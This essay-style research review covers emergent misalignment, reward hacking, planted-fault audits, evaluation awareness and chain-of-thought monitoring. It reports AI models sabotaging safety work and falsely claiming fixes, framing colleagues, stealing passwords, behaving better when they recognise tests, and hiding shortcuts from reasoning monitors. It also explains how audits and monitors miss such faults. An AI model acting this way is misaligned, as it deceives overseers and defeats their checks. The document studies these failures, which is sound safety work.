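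Researchers ran 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after training it on bad code or bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature to the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers. They selected ten and named the strongest, which normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

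The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. An unpleasant character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the whole character, not just the tendency to give such advice. This fits the control experiments, because a teacher who supplies insecure code on request doesn't have to be unpleasant.

The rise in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

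That early rise could be a warning or a false alarm. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on data containing only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained the coding cue. This suggests a warning, though only tentatively, because the two teams mixed the code with different material. In another case, the feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but in other tests it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

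Wang and colleagues list several reasons why their task was easier than a real audit. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was easy to provoke, and they could compare the model just before and just after a short, narrow period of training. They partly removed the first advantage by ranking features using the training examples but not the test questions. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance.

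Later work supports the general picture. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken, and that strengthening some of them again also restores good behaviour. Developers may be able to predict trouble before training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a proposal to flag suspicious datasets by measuring how closely they match an internal direction for an undesirable trait.

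Some internal measurements are less reliable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment but found that a sudden shift in the weights added by fine-tuning did not consistently track behaviour.

Repairs are harder to judge than the feature itself. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for just 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, but they measured this with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues used far more good examples and still found some misalignment when prompts contained a coding cue, though only in 0.41% of answers. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they allowed for differences in answer length.

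### Models that learned to cheat

In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples or traits they trained models on. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that misalignment could also arise from a common accident in training. Developers often have a model write programs and reward it when the programs pass automatic tests. Sometimes the model engages in reward hacking, which means it finds a way to pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests run.

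Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, and according to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, it then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Its misbehavior included sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

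Anthropic next gave the model ordinary safety training on conversations. Misalignment fell to zero in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks. A company that tested the model only in conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, perhaps because training no longer linked cheating to being a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues warn that such an instruction can later trigger the behavior it suppressed. When they used a similar instruction to suppress the Hitler persona, repeating it later brought the persona back nearly every time, and an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes did too.

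Attempts to repeat Anthropic's main result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained four openly available models. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one run, the model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials but averaged only 12.8% over six tests. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two models on more varied tasks. One often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but both scored about zero on the same six tests. A reader replied that several unpublished attempts had also failed, so the published studies may exaggerate how often cheating spreads to other behaviour.

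Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect and tried to prevent it in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then tested its views by questioning it directly, giving it related tasks, arguing with it and having it judge its own cheating. On every measure, it approved of reward hacking more than before. According to the reasoning behind Anthropic's remedy, the model should have been able to learn to cheat without becoming misaligned.

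After further training, the model that had seen the documents became more misaligned than models that had not. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The tests had correctly recorded what the model said about cheating, but its statements were a poor guide to how further training would change it. A certificate based on a model's present behaviour may therefore be unreliable after the next round of fine-tuning.

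The largest follow-up came from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations of recent security incidents, the resulting model stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. But when there was no clear grader and misbehaviour could not earn a reward, the trained model appeared aligned. The researchers said it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

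### Found quickly, once somebody asked

A developer might reply that these effects are not very hard to observe, because Betley's team needed only ordinary questions to discover the first one. A suggestion to poison a husband is easy to notice. If 5.9% of answers are misaligned, asking about 50 questions from the larger set gives a 95% chance of at least one misaligned answer, and any company can afford to run that test.

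This is a good argument for asking such questions after every round of fine-tuning. But Betley called the discovery totally accidental. His team was studying whether models can describe themselves, and asked this model to rate its own alignment. It gave itself 40 out of 100, so they asked it about other things. A company that wanted a coding assistant would have had little reason to test anything beyond its code, such as its answers about marriage.

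The speed of the discovery is also weak evidence about effects that remain unknown. Effects that show up in answers to ordinary questions will naturally be among the first that researchers report. They found the hidden versions later, mostly in models they had trained themselves, when they already knew which cue to try.

Unlike outside testers, developers can see the training data. They can write questions that resemble each part of it, including the coding tasks and the fish recipes, which would have exposed most of Dubiński and colleagues' models with little effort. This would not have helped with the lists of numbers, which contain no clue about what to ask. In that case, developers can compare the model's activations before and after training, as OpenAI did, but they would still have to work out which changes matter.

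## Planting faults in AI models to see whether auditors find them

Developers who examine a newly trained model and find nothing wrong need to know how often the same examination would have found a fault if there had been one. They can measure this by training a fault into a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often the auditors find it. Programmers have done much the same with ordinary software since the 1970s.

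### Error seeding

The idea of planting faults came from radar. Operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, spent long shifts watching for something that almost never happened, so the system put artificial aircraft on their screens to keep them alert. This also showed how well each operator spotted aircraft. In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs in programs, mainly to make programmers less sure of themselves. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones testers had missed.

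Suppose an engineer plants 100 bugs in a program. The testers find 80 of them, along with 40 bugs that nobody planted. If they also found 80% of the unplanted bugs, the program had 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 of those, and 10 of those are still undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If the testers found only 40% of the natural bugs, there were 100 in total, of which 60 remain, but the test results would be the same. Weinberg admitted that nobody can imitate real bugs as well as the radar system could imitate real aircraft.

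Researchers usually plant one fault per AI model and have to train each model separately, so most studies have only a few faults to count.

### One hidden aim and four teams

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, the aim of scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim investigated the model, and three found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

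*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, highlights two techniques from the game that revealed things ordinary questioning did not. One was inspecting the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool OpenAI used to find its "toxic persona" feature. The other was having the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else.

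Three of the four teams found the fault, but all four were looking for the same one, so the result is weak evidence about how often they would find a different fault. In another game from 2025, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

Human teams also can't play the same auditing game twice, because after the first time they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors, which can start afresh as often as researchers like.

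### AI models as auditors

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents. The first, an investigator, could question a model, examine its activations and search its training data. It found the hidden aim from the four-team game only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. When researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Among ten independent copies, each with a 13% chance, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but something would still have to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. The researchers had used this game to improve the investigator as well as to test it, so even 42% may overstate its ability.

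The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, so it is useful to someone who already knows what to look for. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

The third agent, which Anthropic used to assess Claude 4 before release, holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a human had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them. A reader pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, which were deliberately doing safety research badly and writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Sabotaged research is easy to mistake for incompetence. A 70% success rate is less reassuring if the missed behaviours include the ones that matter most.

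### AuditBench

Ten planted behaviours are too few to compare auditing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a larger collection of 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, are obvious in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

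Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first, many models confessed to the behaviour when asked. The researchers then trained them not to, using a milder and a stronger method. They report that the stronger method cut the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on conversations.

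The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times with each set-up and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Giving the model raw text to continue, with a helper AI writing the text | 58.0% |
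| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs its own test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper accounted for the difference because the auditor was bad at using the tools by itself. In two-thirds of the audits where the auditor could give the model raw text to continue, it never did.

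Sheshadri and colleagues also found tools that produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigation. Summaries from Petri correctly described one model as growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. In the model that wrote code to fit the tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded by asking general questions about puzzles. Making models more honest hindered the investigation, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

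How the researchers planted the fault mattered as much as the tool. With the raw-text tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which are themselves raw text, but only about 31% of the time on models trained on conversations. The tool may be good at detecting faults planted through documents in particular. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with the stronger method to keep them from confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and the auditor did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with none.

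A stronger AI auditor would probably use the tools better, so in that respect these figures are too low for an audit in late 2026. But they are also too high, because the test was easier than a real audit. The auditor knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. In a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to find, and all ten of an auditor's suspicions may be false alarms.

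### Tests of a company's own audits

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two versions they had not trained to do so. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI models for deception. It emptied the program's list of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

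An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by tossing a coin for each model. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

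The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it left them out of its summary, and they were obscured in its average scores by thousands of examples of merely odd behaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The task was easier because the researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing.

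Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit that failed to catch a model trained to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. More test conversations of the usual kind would presumably have missed the fault too, because it appeared only when notes carried over from one session to the next. Anthropic adds that its monitoring of models in use does detect this behaviour, and that other tools flag the data used to train it.

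The same document lists the earlier successes, which makes it possible to count how many planted faults they involved:

| Exercise | Faulty models | Found | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human teams, 2025 | 1 | by 3 teams of 4 | researchers worked hard to hide the fault |
| Automated auditor, 2025 | 10 | 7 | instructions told the model to behave oddly |
| Models that had learned to cheat in training | 4 | 4 | subtle, from realistic training |
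| Saboteurs, January 2026 | 3 | 3 (1 without a human) | no attempt to hide |
| Saboteur with a memory file, 2026 | 1 | 0 | chosen to be difficult |

In the third row, a brief human review found alarming deception in all four models. The review also found some worrying behaviour in the four comparison models, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

### What a clean audit is worth

Auditors' success rate on planted faults also shows how often they miss one. Bayes' theorem can then give the chance that a model is faulty even though it passed its audit. Suppose that one new model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that models without one always pass.

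| Where the success rate comes from | Miss rate | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all set-ups | 77.8% | 8.0% |
| AuditBench, conversation only | 64.5% | 6.7% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 42% | 4.5% |
| Automated auditor that found seven of ten | 30% | 3.2% |

A clean audit therefore cuts the risk from 10% to between 3% and 8%, which is useful but not enough to certify that a model is safe. If the audit also wrongly flagged a third of sound models, fewer of them would pass, and the low end of that range would rise from 3.2% to 4.8%.

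The 3.2% is also imprecise. An auditor who finds seven faults out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, which would put the chance of a fault after a clean audit between 0.7% and 6.8%. Even an auditor who finds three saboteurs out of three could, at 95% confidence, have a miss rate as high as 63%. To show at the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, auditors would have to find 59 planted faults in a row.

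AuditBench includes many more audits, 896 for each set-up, but they cover only 14 behaviours. Running more of these audits would give a better estimate of how often the auditor finds those 14, but would not show how well it would do on other behaviours.

### Bowman's case for optimism

In his essay, Bowman accepts that developers won't soon understand AI models well enough to prove them safe. He proposes trial and error, with audits serving as the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model, audit it by several methods, and if they see a warning sign, find the cause and retrain. The plan depends on the hypothesis that if a model of roughly human ability is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal it in time.

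The best argument for this is that a dishonest model would have to evade every check at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its activations, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones, while people spot-checked its work. Six independent methods that each missed half of all dangerous models would together miss only one in 64. Bowman could also point to audits that had found faults nobody planted. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 had found it cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic changed the training, which partly fixed the problem.

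AuditBench gives reason to doubt that auditing tools fail independently. Nearly every tool did poorly on the benchmark's hardest models, and none improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Retraining until the model passes is also risky. Suppose that half of all training attempts produce a dangerous model and the audit misses 30% of those. If each attempt is a fresh start, the first model to pass has a 23% chance of being dangerous, however many attempts came before it. If developers instead adjust the training until the warning sign goes away, they may remove the sign but keep the fault, which raises the miss rate. Bowman acknowledges this problem in *Putting up Bumpers*. He thinks developers with many excellent and varied tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times, but those with only two or three tests might get into trouble after a handful of repetitions.

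He also argues that if researchers who know all the tests can build a misaligned model that passes them, the tests are inadequate. If the researchers try and fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal workings, whereas a fault that arises gradually in ordinary training might be spread more widely. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also warns that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative.

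Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones. Nobody trains a commercial model to deny that it flatters users, and natural faults are often easy to see. The most relevant planted cases are probably the four models that learned to cheat in realistic training, since researchers didn't choose exactly how their misbehaviour would spread. Auditors found all four, but that is a very small sample.

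Natural faults that audits missed are more direct evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the audit was. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the audit had not caught, and suspected there was more. It also worried that models might behave better when they recognise a test.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. Claude Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real and uploaded malicious software to a public repository, from which 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness before, but said its pre-release audits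 had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic then built a test that imitated the exercise, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs would have a 96% chance of exposing the problem. The fault was easy to detect with this test, but the auditors had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

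This case fits Bowman's hypothesis that some known technique could reveal a dangerous fault, since one could here. But the auditors hadn't run that test, and a clean audit is evidence only about the tests they ran. In 2025 Bowman wrote that there had been essentially no natural cases that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That may still be true, though any fault that nobody has caught yet would be missing from his count, and "thorough" testing has to include questions that occur to people only afterwards. His hypothesis is a good reason to keep building audits, but a much weaker reason to treat a pass as proof of safety.

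Anthropic has become a little more cautious. In April it rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic now rated the risk from its models as low rather than very low because it was less certain of its own arguments.

Auditors can avoid the objection that planted faults are artificial by testing a search on faults that occurred naturally. After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The search found the four known incidents, which served the same purpose as planted faults in error seeding, and no others as bad. But finding four out of four is compatible with missing up to 53%. All four also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so a search could be good at finding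 those and poor at finding anything else.

Known faults also lose their value as a test once auditors have prepared for them. Mowshowitz argues, for example, that having an answer to all eight routes to disaster in Anthropic's August report would be reassuring only if Anthropic had not worked out its answers with those eight in mind. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the behaviour in the September assessment. Mythos 5 would now presumably fail its audit, but that would be little evidence that the audit could find a fault nobody has seen before.

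## AI models that recognise tests, and training that hides the evidence

An AI model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently until the test ends. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it has no close parallel in the human cases. A man taking pramipexole might deny gambling when his neurologist asked, but he had still gambled, and his bank statements could prove it. If a model changes its behaviour because it is being tested, there may be no failure to find during the test.

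Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Karnofsky used as a comparison, are the best-known precedent. Their software recognised a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emissions controls only then. The laboratory's readings were accurate, and the cars would have passed again if the test had been repeated. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University put portable instruments in two of the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and it admitted the deception in September 2015.

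Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but evaluation awareness can develop in an AI model without anyone intending it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a stage of training meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During that stage, the share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Reasoning about how a task will be graded often helps a model score well, so training may favour it.

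A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests, and how much weaker depends on which ones it recognises. Suppose it recognises a share r of them and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at its usual rate in the rest. Then 1 − r replaces d in the rule of three. If r is 80%, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. Testers could make up the difference by running five times as many tests. But that assumes the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises every staged opportunity to sabotage research, for example, then 1 − r is zero for sabotage, and more tests of that kind won't help.

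### How researchers measure it

The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions a test unprompted. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this model, which Anthropic released in 2025, told testers it suspected a test or refused to answer for that reason about 13% of the time. In one case it wrote to an automated auditor, "I think you're testing me." This count misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. It can also be too high, because a model may mention that it might be in a test and then carry on as if the situation were real.

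Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents using tools, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so most of the tests can't have been very convincing. The models also answered "test" too often, and sometimes the question itself made them suspicious. This method therefore measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would have suspected one unprompted.

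The third method is to examine the model's activations. Anthropic found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. They were active when the model read a staged series of emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. This evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes, but someone has to interpret the features. A good assistant should be suspicious of a fake email, so activity in the first feature doesn't prove that the model recognises a test.

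### The UK case study

The UK AI Security Institute used the first two methods together in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. One possible task was to make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions that AI was the model being tested. The tested model could sabotage the work by doing it badly.

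The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few conversations, but people read a sample of these and judged every one in it a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work openly, saying for instance that they should not help to train themselves. Refusing isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it accepted the work, so there were fewer useful trials than conversations.

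It is also unclear how much sabotage the grader would have caught. Souly and colleagues say it was hard to tune because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune it on. They add that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection.

The early Opus 4.5, the newer model, mentioned the possibility of a test about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was at least as good at recognising one. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for Opus 4.5. When the researchers asked the models to tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, both could do so, and Opus 4.5 was slightly better, by 2 or 3 percentage points in some settings. Opus 4.5 may simply have wondered about tests less often, rather than hiding its suspicions, but a fall in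 such talk is not evidence that tests have become more convincing.

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but its 0% can't fairly be compared with the other figures because the researchers had no access to its reasoning and the model wrote little while using tools. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 also depend on the method. Anthropic counted challenges and refusals in its own tests, which gave 13%, while the institute counted any mention of a possible test in scenarios designed to be tempting.

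### Changing what a model suspects

None of these measurements shows whether recognising a test changes what a model does. To find out, researchers have to alter the model's recognition of the test while keeping the task the same.

In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tested a way to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two models to reason about a written set of rules against such actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models write more about being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers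 removed remarks about tests from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added some. So some of the improvement probably came from recognising the test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this may have confounded the result. The fall was so large, though, that recognition probably doesn't explain all of it.

Anthropic suppressed the features inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent suspicion of being tested. The model then talked about tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its better scores. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but test results would still overstate how well it behaves without the reminder.

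This kind of experiment is harder to interpret than editing a line of text. Suppressing a feature for fake content might make a model more gullible as well as less aware of tests, and the extra misbehaviour might come from the gullibility. Researchers have to check that suppressing unrelated features doesn't have the same effect.

A much cruder experiment from November 2026 found a larger change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

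Fable 5.2 had also looked honest on a set of such tasks, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming benchmark. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and is better mainly in tasks that are recognisably traps. The work took only a couple of days, and the comparison with and without the extra line used only one task. If the conclusion holds up, though, the 10% figure is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Even the 34% could be too low, because the model may have suspected a trap in some of the runs without the line.

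### Worse in the test than in real use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse when they recognised a test, unlike the Volkswagens, which performed better. They compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an AI agent respects a warning it comes across during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

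All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The reason seems to be how the models interpreted the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

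Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment to check whether the more capable attempts simply guessed better and behaved better too. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success, but telling it the right purpose raised its success substantially and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. This may also explain why peralice's single line had such a strong effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned a test and described it as measuring behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. This is only a guess, because the models were also different.

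A test can also bring out much worse behaviour than disregarding a warning. The cheating model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained at Anthropic normally refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every result is too good. They don't know whether a result is too good or too bad until they compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Even their comparison was approximate, because no real situation matched the test exactly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a statement from early December 2026, notes that models which did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could rank models even though it couldn't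 give their failure rates.

Models also sometimes suspect that they are being tested when they aren't. The six models wrote that they were in a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from their real work, compared with 57.0% to 83.7% in the actual test. The real cases all involved something like a warning, and such suspicion is far rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. But a false suspicion can do harm. Claude Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence that its surroundings were real while it was in real organisations' systems.

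### Making tests more realistic

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, testers can try to remove those details. The UK institute began with Petri, the program that runs its own test conversations. In Petri, another AI model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. That model sometimes invents suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The institute built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with its usual tools and instructions.

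To see whether this helped, the researchers took real programming sessions by the institute's own staff, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the imitation. They then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The imitation clearly succeeded for ordinary tasks, but models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often citing how sensitive and high-stakes they were. Sonnet 4.5 did find the new versions of those scenarios less test-like than the originals 74% of the time.

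UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as the difference between awareness that comes from the environment and awareness that comes from the task. Better engineering can reduce the first. The second may be unavoidable, because a chance to sabotage safety research is unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate a test. If real requests of the same kind would make the model just as suspicious, its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in use. This is a fair point, but it weakens as AI companies give models more of their real safety research, because such requests will then become routine in use.

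When a model mentions a test, Petri can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. If testers keep only the last attempt, it may be one that the model believed, or merely one in which the model didn't mention its doubts. The institute expects this to be a minor problem for current models because Petri doesn't search very hard for alternatives, and it also reports averages over all the attempts.

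OpenAI builds tests from real conversations by removing identifying details and having a new model continue from the same point, while another AI simulates the results of any tools. This removes many artificial cues, but OpenAI says that inconsistencies in the simulated results can still reveal the test. It also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify. Anthropic similarly builds scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. But Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities.

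A Google model released in October 2026 also showed signs of recognising tests. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for the model, Mowshowitz says that this evaluation awareness was much higher than before, and that the evidence is mixed on how much it affected the results.

Watching models at work is the equivalent of putting instruments in a Volkswagen. OpenAI monitors its internal agents this way, and found that one had switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. Because the work is real, nobody has to design a realistic test. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, and some failures are too serious to wait for. Monitors can also overlook failures, and a safeguard that blocks a harmful action prevents anyone from seeing what would have followed.

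### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, which is one of the best methods available. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o needed only an instruction to read another model's reasoning to be very effective at spotting reward hacking, because the reasoning often stated the plan to cheat.

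Training can damage this instrument. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Because shortcuts often earn a reward, the model may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them, much as the bonus scheme of Wentworth's software executive removed the error messages.

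This happened by accident at Google, in a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts was applied to the written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

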